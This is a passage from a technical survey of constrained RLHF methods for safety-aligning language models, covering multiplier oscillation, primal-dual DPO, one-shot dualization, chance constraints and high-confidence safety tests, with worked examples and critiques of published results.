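This kind of delay can cause oscillation even in a very simple game. Let x be the amount by which the model exceeds its limit, and let λ be the multiplier's distance from its equilibrium value, so that both can be negative. The payoff is xλ, and the equilibrium is at x = λ = 0. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates are:

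x ← x − 0.1λ and λ ← λ + 0.1x

As long as x is positive, the multiplier keeps rising. It is therefore at its highest just when x gets back to zero, and it pushes the model well past the limit. The squared distance from the equilibrium after one step is

(x − 0.1λ)² + (λ + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + λ²)

so the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5 per cent, at every step. The pair completes a circle in about 63 steps, ending 37 per cent further out than it started. After 1,000 steps the distance is about 145 times as large.

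A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. With a step of 0.01, the distance still grows by 65 per cent over 10,000 steps. However, if the distance starts at 1, the average of x over those steps is at most 0.027 in size, so the average can be close to the equilibrium while the last model is far from it. If the players take turns, so that the multiplier responds to the updated model, they circle at a roughly constant distance. A moving average of the costs, as in Safe RLHF, adds further delay.

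### Ways to damp the oscillation

**Slower multiplier steps.** Suppose the model player's objective also includes the term (k/2)x², which gives it curvature. Simultaneous updates then converge if the multiplier's step size is below k and the model's own step is reasonably small. The KL penalty provides some curvature. Without any, the updates don't converge, however small the multiplier's step. With a slower multiplier, however, the model may violate its limit for longer before the penalty grows large enough to correct it.

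**Proportional and derivative terms.** The usual multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. A proportional term adds κ times the current violation x, so the penalty weight becomes λ + κx. In the game, this has the same effect as curvature of κ. With a step of 0.1 and κ = 1, the distance eventually shrinks by about 4.6 per cent per step. Ramirez and colleagues used such a term to solve the cosine problem. A derivative term responds to changes in the violation. It only slows the cycle in this game, but it can help when momentum keeps the model moving in its old direction. Both terms pass noise in the measured costs directly into the penalty.

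**Optimistic updates.** Each player replaces its current gradient with an estimate of the next one, calculated as twice the current gradient minus the previous one. When both players do this with a step of 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per step instead of growing by that amount. The multiplier's estimated gradients add up to the sum of all violations plus the latest one, so an optimistic multiplier is an integral controller with a small proportional term.

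**Rectified penalties.** A rectified penalty is a fixed coefficient c times the violation, and zero once the model meets the limit. With no multiplier to adjust, it avoids cycling between the model and the multiplier. The coefficient only has to be large enough. In the cosine problem, any c above 2 makes the best feasible point the minimum, which no coefficient on an ordinary penalty can do. But because the penalty applies only above the limit, noise in a batch's average cost can switch it on or off. Rectifying each response's cost separately suits PPO better, but very safe responses then no longer offset harmful ones, which makes the constraint stricter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also proposes a fixed penalty in place of an adjusted multiplier.

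### A convergence result for the last model

In February 2026, Li and colleagues proved that optimistic updates make the last policy converge, with any number of constraints. They assume that some policy meets every limit with slack, that all rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least p. If each policy update is exact and every distribution over responses is available, then

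KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ‖λ* − λ_t‖² ≤ constant × qᵗ

for some q below 1, where π* and λ* are the optimal policy and multipliers.

For a neural network, the bound has an extra error term that doesn't shrink with more rounds. This term depends on the error in each policy update, and part of it grows as 1/p², where p is the probability of a response. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, which would multiply the update error by about 10⁶⁰. The theorem supports the method in small problems, but its bound is useless for a language model that writes full responses.

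Li and colleagues illustrate the result with a choice between two actions. The first has a reward of 1 and the second 0, and the policy may choose the first at most 30 per cent of the time. The reference policy already chooses it 30 per cent of the time, β is 0.05, and both players use a step size of 0.6. Ordinary updates kept oscillating, while optimistic ones converged. The curvature rule above explains the oscillation, because the KL penalty's curvature at the solution is 0.05/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.24, well below the multiplier's step size. Near the solution, ordinary updates should also converge with a multiplier step below 0.24, so the example mainly shows that optimistic updates can converge with larger steps.

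The language-model experiment has the same limitation, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that would destabilise ordinary updates. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Safe RLHF and used its reward and cost models, with about 27,000 training prompts, but they raised the policy's learning rate about fivefold and the multiplier's step from 0.01–0.04 to 0.5. The optimistic version met the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the ordinary version became less safe. This suggests that optimism makes training less sensitive to the step size, but not that it beats a well-tuned ordinary run. The implementation also differs from the theorem, since it uses PPO for the policy and extrapolates only the multiplier's gradient.

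### Primal-dual DPO

DPO can't use the reward r − λc directly, because annotators compare responses for helpfulness and harm separately and never for the combination. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, solve this by rearranging the formula for the best policy. For a given multiplier, it expresses the cost in terms of the reward and the policy:

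c = (1/λ)·[r − β·log(π/π_ref) − a term that depends only on the prompt]

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Du and colleagues first train a model π_r on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO, and use β·log(π_r/π_ref) in place of the unknown reward r. They then fit π to the harm comparisons.

The reference model cancels as well, which leaves a simple loss for each pair of responses:

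−log σ( (β/λ)·[log(π/π_r) for the safer response − log(π/π_r) for the more harmful one] )

This is ordinary DPO on the harm comparisons, with π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the KL weight. A higher multiplier lets the policy move further from the helpful model towards safety. The outer loop can use a standard DPO trainer as its learner and change only the KL weight between calls.

The method trains two models, the helpful one and the final one, whereas Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy. But the outer loop must still measure the policy's cost. In the theoretical version, people repeatedly judge whether sampled responses are safe, and the algorithm converts the share of "unsafe" judgments into a cost.

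The theoretical version also trains a new policy for each multiplier and returns one of the K policies at random, so it is a full reduction rather than the shortcut. The optimisation error in its objective and constraint shrinks as 1/√K. Further error comes from the cost estimates and from gaps in the preference data. The analysis treats every pair of prompt and response as unrelated to all others, so its data error grows with the square root of the number of possible pairs, which is far too large for a useful bound on real text. A second version collects new comparisons during training, so it doesn't depend on how well the original data cover the possible responses, but its bound still grows with the number of pairs.

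The experiments don't test this algorithm directly. Most of them fix the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another version starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and adjusts the multiplier for 20 steps, which takes less than an hour but requires a cost model from Safe RLHF. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, both versions scored better than all the other methods under Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, the final Safe RLHF model did better than either version, though it needs much more memory to train.

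Du and colleagues also varied the limit in the adjusted version and scored the results on the Safe RLHF test prompts. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 improved helpfulness by 5.7 points. Such a small change should hardly matter, so the outcome of a 20-step run may depend on chance or on exactly when the multiplier changes direction. With the same prompts and scoring models, the version with λ fixed at 3 scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness. All four runs with an adjusted multiplier scored far lower for harmlessness, and only one scored higher for helpfulness. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that adjusting the multiplier significantly improves performance.

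## Language models: finding the multipliers before or between training runs

With a KL penalty, the learner's best response has a known formula, so a developer can predict the effect of any multiplier without training a model. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds the multipliers first and then trains the language model once. The multipliers stay fixed during training, so they cannot oscillate as they can in Safe RLHF.

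Their constraint requires the trained model's average safety score s(x, y), where higher is safer, to exceed the reference model's by at least b. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change this difference, so the scores need no fixed zero point, as they would if the constraint limited the score itself.

### The dual function in closed form

Write h for the safety score minus the reference model's average score minus b, so that the constraint requires an average h of at least 0. For a fixed multiplier λ, the learner maximises E[r + λh] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). Now define the policy

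π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r + λh)/β) / Z_λ(x)

Here Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, so it equals the reference model's average of exp((r + λh)/β). Solving the formula for r + λh and substituting the result into the learner's objective gives, for each prompt,

β·ln Z_λ(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best response is therefore π_λ, with a value of β·ln Z_λ(x). Averaging over prompts gives the dual function, which is the best value the learner can achieve at each λ:

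D(λ) = β · E_x[ ln E_ref[ exp((r + λh)/β) ] ]

Since the learner maximises here, the multiplier player minimises D, which is convex. Its slope at λ is the average h under π_λ, which is the policy's safety gain minus b. If the slope at zero is negative, the optimal multiplier is the point where the slope is zero, so the policy's safety gain is exactly b. The best response is unique, so the developer doesn't need a mixture. The argument requires that some policy has a safety gain greater than b.

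D contains only averages over the reference model's responses, so the developer can sample several responses to each prompt, score them, and weight each in proportion to exp((r + λs)/β). Subtracting the reference model's average safety score and b from the weighted average safety score gives an estimate of D's slope. Gradient descent then adjusts the multipliers, one per constraint. The same samples work for any b or β.

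### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model. One has a reward of 1 and a safety score of 0, and the other has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 1. Let β be 1 and the required gain in average safety score be 0.2. The reference model's average safety score is 0.5, so the policy must choose the safe response at least 70 per cent of the time.

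Under π_λ, the odds of the safe response are e^(λ−1). Setting them to 0.7/0.3 gives λ = 1 + ln(7/3), or about 1.85.

| λ | Probability of the safe response | Safety gain | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | −0.23 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.85 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The constraint lowers the average reward from 0.73 to 0.30. The objective, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty, falls from 0.62 to 0.22. The dual function at λ = 1.85 is also 0.22, so there is no duality gap.

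### With reward models or from preferences alone

Huang and colleagues turn this into two algorithms. MoCAN uses existing reward and safety models:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Minimise the estimated dual function to find λ.
3. Take pairs of responses and label one of each pair as preferred, at random, with the probability that the first wins equal to σ of its lead in r + λs.
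4. Run DPO once on these artificial preferences.

PeCAN needs only human comparisons. It first trains one DPO model for helpfulness and one for each safety property. It then replaces each missing score with β times the log of the corresponding model's probability ratio to the reference model, and the remaining steps are the same. With m safety properties, this takes m + 2 training runs in total, so "one-shot" describes only the last step.

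### Inaccurate scoring models

Scoring models make errors, but only errors in the difference between two responses to the same prompt matter. Suppose that, for pairs of reference responses, these errors have a root mean square of at most ε_s for safety. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy π misses the required gain by at most

(ε_s/√2) · (1 + √E_ref[(π/π_ref)²])

In the two-response example, this is about 1.5 times ε_s. But if training moved all the probability to responses that together had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference model, the figure would be about 23 times ε_s. A scoring model can be accurate on the reference model's typical responses but wrong on the ones that training makes common.

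A similar bound holds for the objective, but it assumes that the true optimum also meets the limit according to the flawed safety model. The optimum usually lies exactly on the limit, so a slight underestimate of its safety breaks this assumption. Both bounds apply to the exact policy π_λ, not to a network trained to imitate it.

### Predicted and measured safety after one run

Huang and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Safe RLHF and used its reward and cost models, with the sign of the cost reversed. They estimated the dual function from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained eight models with β = 0.1.

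| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the measured interval, and the other two are slightly too low. This is good evidence that a developer can choose the multiplier in advance in this setting.

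The match is weaker evidence that the trained models came close to π_λ. At β = 0.1, each extra point of r + λs multiplies a response's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the scores ranged over tens of points. Nearly all the weight for a prompt therefore tends to fall on the highest-scoring of its 128 responses. The exact policy π_λ would favour even higher-scoring responses that are too rare to appear in such a sample. The match suggests that DPO improved safety about as much as picking the highest-scoring of 128 responses would.

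When GPT-4 judged the responses, MoCAN gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among the methods tested, including Safe RLHF. PeCAN did slightly worse, mainly because, according to Huang and colleagues, its DPO models scored responses less reliably than the dedicated reward and cost models.

Each training run took about 15 hours on one GPU. The estimated saving of 25 per cent or more over earlier methods is based partly on a reported 20 hours for the constrained RLHF of Moskovitz and colleagues. That work used a different model, data set and GPU, so the comparison is weak evidence that the method itself is faster.

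### When safe responses are rare

The estimate of the multiplier becomes unreliable when the reference model seldom gives a safe response. If the safe response in the two-response example instead has a probability of only 0.001, a gain of 0.2 requires a probability of 0.201, and the correct multiplier is about 6.5.

With 128 samples per prompt, however, 88 per cent of prompts yield no safe response. Reweighting cannot favour a response that is missing from the sample, so the estimated probability of a safe response never exceeds 12 per cent. The required gain looks impossible, so gradient descent raises the multiplier without limit. A finite estimate of the multiplier requires at least 225 samples per prompt, and an accurate one requires many more.

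Less extreme cases cause the same error in a milder form. Huang and colleagues found that the estimated multiplier was too large with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially when the required gain was high. The number of prompts mattered less, and 600 were usually enough. Their starting model gives both safe and unsafe responses, so the experiments do not test the case where safe responses are very rare.

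Training is also less effective when safe responses are rare. If MoCAN draws its training pairs from the reference model in this example, only about 1 pair in 500 contains a safe response. Even with the correct multiplier, DPO would have little data to learn safe behaviour from. The developer could add safe responses written by people or by another model, but would then have to correct for the higher share of safe responses when estimating the dual function.

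### Why a network may need a different multiplier

Even with perfect estimates, the multiplier is correct only for a learner that reaches π_λ. Suppose DPO changes the log-odds in the original two-response example by only 80 per cent of the intended amount. At λ = 1.85, the trained model then gives the safe response 66 per cent of the time and gains 0.16 instead of 0.2. Meeting the limit requires λ = 2.06, which the developer can discover only by measuring the trained model.

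Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, therefore put the trained model back into the outer loop:

```
1  start with the λ found by the one-run method
2  repeat:  train the model with DPO for the score r + λs
3           measure its safety gain on newly generated responses
4           λ ← max(0, λ − η·(gain − b))
```

In their theory, each round trains the best available network for the current multiplier. The parametrisation gap ν measures how closely the network can match any policy. For every policy, some setting of the network's parameters must meet two conditions. For each prompt, the absolute differences between the network's response probabilities and the policy's must add up to at most ν. The network's KL divergence from the reference model must also be within ν of the policy's.

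This condition is demanding because "every possible policy" includes one that always gives the same arbitrary response to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues consider a small ν reasonable because large networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, but they don't measure ν.

Let M be a bound on the size of the reward and of h, and let L be the greatest curvature of the dual function. If the network uses the multiplier from the closed form, its average safety differs from that of the best constrained policy by at most

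√(2L · (M + β + Mλ) · ν)

As in the bound of Elenter and colleagues, the square root makes this guarantee weak. In the two-response example, L is 0.25 and M is 1, so a gap of ν = 0.01 allows a safety error of 0.14. If the required gain is 0.2, the guaranteed gain is only 0.06. Reducing the error to 0.01 would require ν to be about 0.00005.

The theory does not explain why several runs should work better than one. When the multiplier is optimal for the network, the corresponding bound is

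2√((L + L²/μ) · (M + β + Mλ) · ν)

where μ is the curvature of the dual function at its minimum. Since μ is at most L, this is at least twice the one-run bound if the multipliers are similar. In the example, it is 0.29 instead of 0.14. The case for several runs therefore rests on the experiments.

### One run compared with several

The experiments used much shorter training runs than the theory assumes. Zhang and colleagues trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data, at each of four multiplier values. The one-run method used four epochs with a fixed multiplier. Both methods started from the Safe RLHF base model and used the same scoring models. The table shows the average improvements over the reference model on test prompts.

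| Required safety gain | Safety, one run | Safety, several runs | Helpfulness, one run | Helpfulness, several runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

With several runs, the average met the required gain at every level except 4. The paper prints identical results for levels 3 and 4, down to the confidence intervals, so one set may be a copying error. The one-run method fell short of the required gain at levels 3 to 7 and exceeded it at 8 and 9. Helpfulness was higher with several runs at every level.

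The poor one-run results conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who predicted a gain of 2.8 at one multiplier and measured about that much. Here, training with a required gain of 3 produced a gain of only 0.4 with the same base model, scoring models and β. The studies trained for different numbers of epochs and with different batch sizes, so such details may matter as much as the multiplier. Measuring the trained model helps because the measurement includes the effect of those details. The confidence intervals describe variation between responses, so they don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

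Training took about 160 minutes with either method, and the three additional rounds of generating and scoring responses took another 150 minutes. When GPT-4o mini compared the two methods' responses, it judged those from several runs better on both qualities at most levels, and safer at every level on 100 deliberately harmful prompts.

A second experiment required gains in both harmlessness and humour while training for helpfulness. It tested 14 pairs of required gains using only the several-run method, so it doesn't compare that method with a single run. The averages met both requirements for seven pairs. Four other pairs missed a requirement by less than 0.04, and three missed by more. As the requirements rose, the gain in helpfulness fell from 1.11 to slightly below zero.

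The largest miss came from the optimisation, since the requirements were achievable. The model trained for gains of 0.3 in harmlessness and 1.2 in humour achieved only 0.18 and 0.94, but the model trained for gains of 1 and 1 achieved 1.08 and 1.21, which meets both requirements. Three training rounds were evidently not enough to find suitable multipliers or a good response to them.

### Aligning for one quality at a time

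Because exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b), a developer can apply the reward and the safety score in separate steps. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) first align the model for helpfulness with KL weight β, then use the result as the reference model for safety training with KL weight β/λ. Du and colleagues use the same second step in primal-dual DPO.

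In the two-response example, helpfulness training lowers the probability of the safe response from 50 to 27 per cent. Safety training at λ = 1.85 then multiplies the odds of the safe response by 6.3, which raises its probability to 70 per cent, as before. In theory, the order of training makes no difference, though the argument works only for the KL penalty used here.

The steps can use different data and algorithms. One option is KTO, which learns from single responses labelled as desirable or undesirable and doesn't need pairs. A developer can also start from a model that someone else has aligned for helpfulness.

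Wachi and colleagues try several values of β/λ, or train one model with a deliberately large multiplier and average its weights with those of the helpful model. Neither method computes the multiplier from a required safety level. If log-probabilities were linear in the weights, apart from normalisation, giving the safer model a share q of the average would have the same effect as multiplying its λ by q. Real networks are not linear in their weights, but the developer can measure the safety of each merged model and choose q without further training.

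Their theory shows why a rough guess at the multiplier may be a problem. The bounds on lost reward and on constraint violation both contain a factor that can reach

exp(2B · |error in λ| / β)

where B limits the size of the scores. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the multiplier gives a factor of about 7, and an error of 0.5 gives about 22,000. These are worst-case figures, and measuring the final model is far more informative.

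The experiments again used the Safe RLHF base model and preference data. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Wachi and colleagues separated the two sets because, in early tests on provocative prompts, GPT-4 rated very cautious models as more helpful than the researchers did.

Models that used DPO for the safety step beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety, whether the helpfulness step used DPO or KTO. Using KTO for the safety step worked much worse. Reversing the order of the two steps usually gave similar results but made a clear difference at one setting, so trained networks do not fully follow the formula. Merging the helpful model with the safer one worked better than merging two models each trained for a single quality. These experiments show a good trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but they do not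 test whether the method can meet a limit set in advance.

### Several sources of preferences and a fixed data set

The constraint can also protect a group of people. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) maximises the average reward of a target population while keeping a protected group's average reward above a minimum. Both groups judge the same pairs of responses, and the developer can't collect more data. The method fits a separate reward function to each group's judgments and finds the multiplier by minimising the dual function.

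Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the largest errors in the estimated rewards of the target population and the protected group. After T steps of gradient descent, the policy misses the protected group's minimum by at most

ε₂ + L·R/(T + 1)

where L is at least the greatest curvature of the estimated dual function and R is the multiplier bound. The loss in the objective is at most ε₁²/(2β) + R·ε₂. Errors in the protected group's reward are therefore more costly when the multiplier may be large, while small errors in the target population's reward have little effect.

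A more cautious version raises the minimum by ε₂ and searches for the multiplier by bisection, always keeping a multiplier whose policy meets the raised minimum. If the error bound holds, the returned policy meets the original minimum with no shortfall. In the two-response example, an ε₂ of 0.05 would raise the target for the safe response from 70 to 75 per cent, raise the multiplier to 2.1 and lower the average reward from 0.30 to 0.25. The algorithm reports failure if no policy is certain to meet the raised minimum with slack.

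These guarantees assume that each reward is a linear function of known features and that the algorithm can compute averages under π_λ exactly. Exact averages are feasible for a short list of candidate responses, but not for free text. The minimum is also an absolute level, so the protected group's reward needs a meaningful zero point. Latham and Moharrami note that requiring a gain over the reference model avoids this problem but is a different constraint. If the group's reward is very low under the reference model, it may still be low after a fixed gain.

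Their experiment used a policy that chose between two existing responses to each prompt, without training a language model. The training data were about 74,000 comparisons from the Safe RLHF dataset. The objective was safety, and the constraint required the policy to achieve 70 per cent of the available improvement in estimated helpfulness. The policy missed this target by 0.0006 on the training data and met it on the test data, while estimated safety also improved.

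The helpfulness scores came from the same fitted reward function that the algorithm optimised, so the result confirms that the optimisation works but not that people would find the responses helpful. The main formula for the reward error grows roughly as e^(2B), where B is the maximum length of the reward parameter vector. The longest fitted vector had a length of about 116, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for this experiment.

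### Using the multiplier without training

A developer can also apply the multiplier when the model answers a user. The simplest version samples n responses from the reference model, scores them, and picks one with probability proportional to exp((r + λs)/β). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes another such method.

The slope of the estimated dual function is calculated using the same weighted choice among n samples that the simple sampler makes. If the developer uses the same n to find λ and to answer users, the predicted safety gain is therefore correct on average for prompts of the same kind, even when n is too small to approximate π_λ. Unlike a trained network, the sampler has no parametrisation gap or training error, although errors in the scoring models remain.

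The developer can also change the limit at any time by recomputing λ. But every answer requires generating and scoring n responses, so the extra computation grows with use, whereas a trained model generates only one response per answer. If safe responses are rare, the sampler may still draw none, and it can only pick from the n responses it has drawn.

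## What a satisfied constraint does and does not establish

In the running example, a satisfied constraint means that a cost model gave the assistant's responses to a fixed set of prompts an average harm score of at most 0.1. The assistant can still be unsafe for four reasons. The average can be low even if a few responses are severely harmful. The average may be higher on new prompts of the same kind. The cost model may score harmful responses too low. Users may send different kinds of prompts from those used in training.

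### Averages that hide severe failures

Suppose 95 per cent of an assistant's responses have a harm score of 0.06 and the other 5 per cent have a score of 0.86. The average is 0.1, so the assistant meets the limit even though one response in twenty is severely harmful. An assistant that scores 0.1 on every response has the same average, so the outer loop treats the two identically. This can happen with a single model as well as with a mixture.

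If scores can't be negative, keeping the average at or below 0.1 limits how often responses can fail severely. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.1/0.8, or 12.5 per cent, of responses can score 0.8 or more. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that the average alone guarantees little more than this, because for any rate below 12.5 per cent, some distribution of scores satisfies the constraint and exceeds 0.8 at that rate.

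The cost model in Safe RLHF removes even this protection because it gives harmless responses negative scores, which can offset the positive scores of harmful ones. If 97 per cent of responses score −1 and 3 per cent score 30, the average is −0.07, which meets a limit of 0.

### Limiting how many examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab replace the average with a chance constraint, which limits how often a quantity may exceed a threshold. They apply it to harmful fine-tuning, where further training on new data makes a model less safe. They take 5,000 prompts with known safe responses and compute how far the log-probability of each response has fallen since fine-tuning began. Call this drop Δᵢ. The problem is then:

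minimise the fine-tuning loss subject to (share of safety examples with Δᵢ > τ) ≤ α

The main experiments use τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so at most 5 per cent of the safe responses may become more than about 10 per cent less likely.

The share of violations is an average of zeros and ones, so an outer loop could enforce this limit like any other. Entesari and Fazlyab use gradients instead. The share has no useful gradient, so they replace each zero or one with a ramp, max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0), which is at least 1 for every violation. If the ramp's average is at most α, so is the share of violations.

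With β = 10, as in the main experiments, the ramp is 10·Δᵢ for responses that became less likely and zero for the rest. The method therefore limits the average drop to 0.005 and counts improvements as zero, so gains on some examples can't offset losses on others. One example in 1,000 could still drop by 5, which would make its safe response about 150 times less likely.

At each step, the algorithm checks whether the ordinary fine-tuning gradient would keep the model within the limit. If not, it subtracts the smallest multiple of the constraint's gradient that would, to a first approximation, keep it there. This multiple acts as a multiplier, but the algorithm recalculates it at every step rather than accumulating past violations. The guarantee that the model stays within the limit requires exact gradients, but the experiments estimate them from ten examples at a time.

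The experiments used three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks, which were classifying the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles by topic and solving school maths problems. Half of the 1,000 training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. A separate classifier then labelled the models' responses to 700 harmful prompts. The table shows the share of harmful responses, followed by accuracy, for the maths task.

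| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% / 17.0% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 36.0% / 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% / 25.0% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 54.8% / 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% / 17.5% | 89.4% / 35.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

The constraint kept harm close to its starting level but greatly reduced accuracy for two of the three models. On the other two tasks, accuracy was at most about 5 points lower than with plain fine-tuning.

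However, the limit is relative to the starting model, so it preserves whatever harm that model already does. The Llama model was already responding harmfully to 79 per cent of the prompts before fine-tuning on maths. Preparatory training on safe responses had evidently raised the rate from 55 per cent.

No baseline uses the same algorithm to limit the average drop, so the experiments don't show how much the chance constraint itself contributes. Raising the permitted rate α from 1 to 20 per cent had little effect in a test on film reviews with the smallest model. The share of harmful responses stayed between 30 and 32 per cent, and the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rose from 0.70 to 0.73.

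Entesari and Fazlyab also solved this problem with a primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier during training. This method doesn't need a separate gradient calculation for the constraint, which would double the time each training step takes. The table compares the two methods on the smallest model, again with harmful responses first and accuracy second.

| Task | Gradient correction | Primal-dual |
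|---|---|---|
| News topics | 32.4% / 93.0% | 34.6% / 93.5% |
| School maths | 30.3% / 14.0% | 38.0% / 15.5% |
| Film reviews | 31.7% / 94.0% | 31.1% / 94.0% |

The only large difference is in maths, where both methods left the model less accurate than before fine-tuning. This comparison has no figures for variation between runs. In the main maths experiment, the harmful share had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across three runs, so a 7.7-point difference is weak evidence that the gradient correction is safer.

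### Why limits fail on new data

The best model that meets a limit usually sits exactly on it, because any slack could be used to improve the objective. On new data from the same population, sampling error alone would put the model over the limit about half the time.

Choosing among many models increases the risk of selecting one that appears to satisfy a constraint but does not. Suppose 100 candidate models all exceed the constraint's limit by 2 percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. Each model has a 16 per cent chance of appearing to meet the limit. If the errors are independent, at least one model almost certainly will, and training may select it because it appears to comply.

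Fairness constraints are especially prone to overfitting because some of them depend on small groups. Deng and colleagues trained ResNet-10 image networks on an unbalanced set of celebrity photos and found that the gap between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for classification error.

### A separate data set for the multipliers

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives the two players different data. The learner trains on one set, and the outer loop measures the constraints on another, much as developers use a validation set to choose other training settings. The multiplier player has only one number per constraint to fit to the quirks of the validation set, whereas a network may have millions of parameters to fit to those of the training set.

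In the theoretical version, the multipliers come from a finite grid, and the learner always returns the same model for the same multipliers. The grid and the training set therefore determine the list of possible models before the outer loop uses any validation data, so a standard bound for finite lists applies. With 10,000 validation examples, an optimisation error of 0.01 and one limit on a score between 0 and 1, the bound gives 95 per cent confidence that the true average score of every model in the run is within 0.023 of the measured one. The size of the network does not affect this margin.

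This bound makes the measured violations trustworthy, but guaranteeing that they are small requires a feasibility margin larger than a sum of errors that includes the learner's overfitting. The players also no longer optimise the same function, so the proof relies on the proxy-Lagrangian and swap regret, like the earlier method that gave the learner a smooth substitute for a count.

The experiments used a simpler version with gradient steps. One variant split the training data in half between the players, and the other gave both players all of it. The table shows the test error and then the largest violation in percentage points, averaged over 100 random splits. A negative violation means the classifier stayed strictly within every limit.

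| Task | Same data for both players | Separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Communities with high crime | 17.3% / 2.2 | 19.9% / −0.8 |
| Matching business listings | 22.2% / 7.3 | 22.1% / 7.2 |
| Adult income | 15.6% / 1.1 | 16.9% / 0.5 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 35.3% / 3.8 | 37.8% / 0.4 |

On three of the four tasks, using separate data to enforce the limits cut the violation by more than half. The error rose by 1.3 to 2.6 points, probably in part because the learner had only half as many examples. For the business listings, training didn't meet the limits even on the data used to enforce them, so better generalisation could not have fixed the problem.

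### A statistical test before release

The outer loop uses the validation set in every round, so a final check needs data that neither player has seen. Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, build in such a check. They train a candidate model on one part of the data and use the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on its constraint value. They return the model if the bound is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The probability of returning a model that violates the constraint is then at most δ, which the developer chooses.

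For an average harm score, the bound can be the measured average plus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. With s = 0.3, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the added term is 0.012, so an assistant passes a limit of 0.1 only if its measured average is 0.088 or less. The test works for a single model and, unlike the guarantees for the outer loop, requires no assumption about the learner error.

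The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, not the probability that a returned model is unsafe. For example, if every candidate slightly violates the constraint, few will pass the test, but every one that passes will be unsafe.

Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If ten unsafe candidates each have an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65 per cent. Testing up to ten candidates at δ/10 each restores the guarantee, provided that the developer learns nothing from a failed test except that the candidate failed.

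*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds this test to Safe RLHF. A model trained exactly to the limit would often fail the test, so the method tightens the limit during training. It requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit, and enforces this by adjusting a multiplier.

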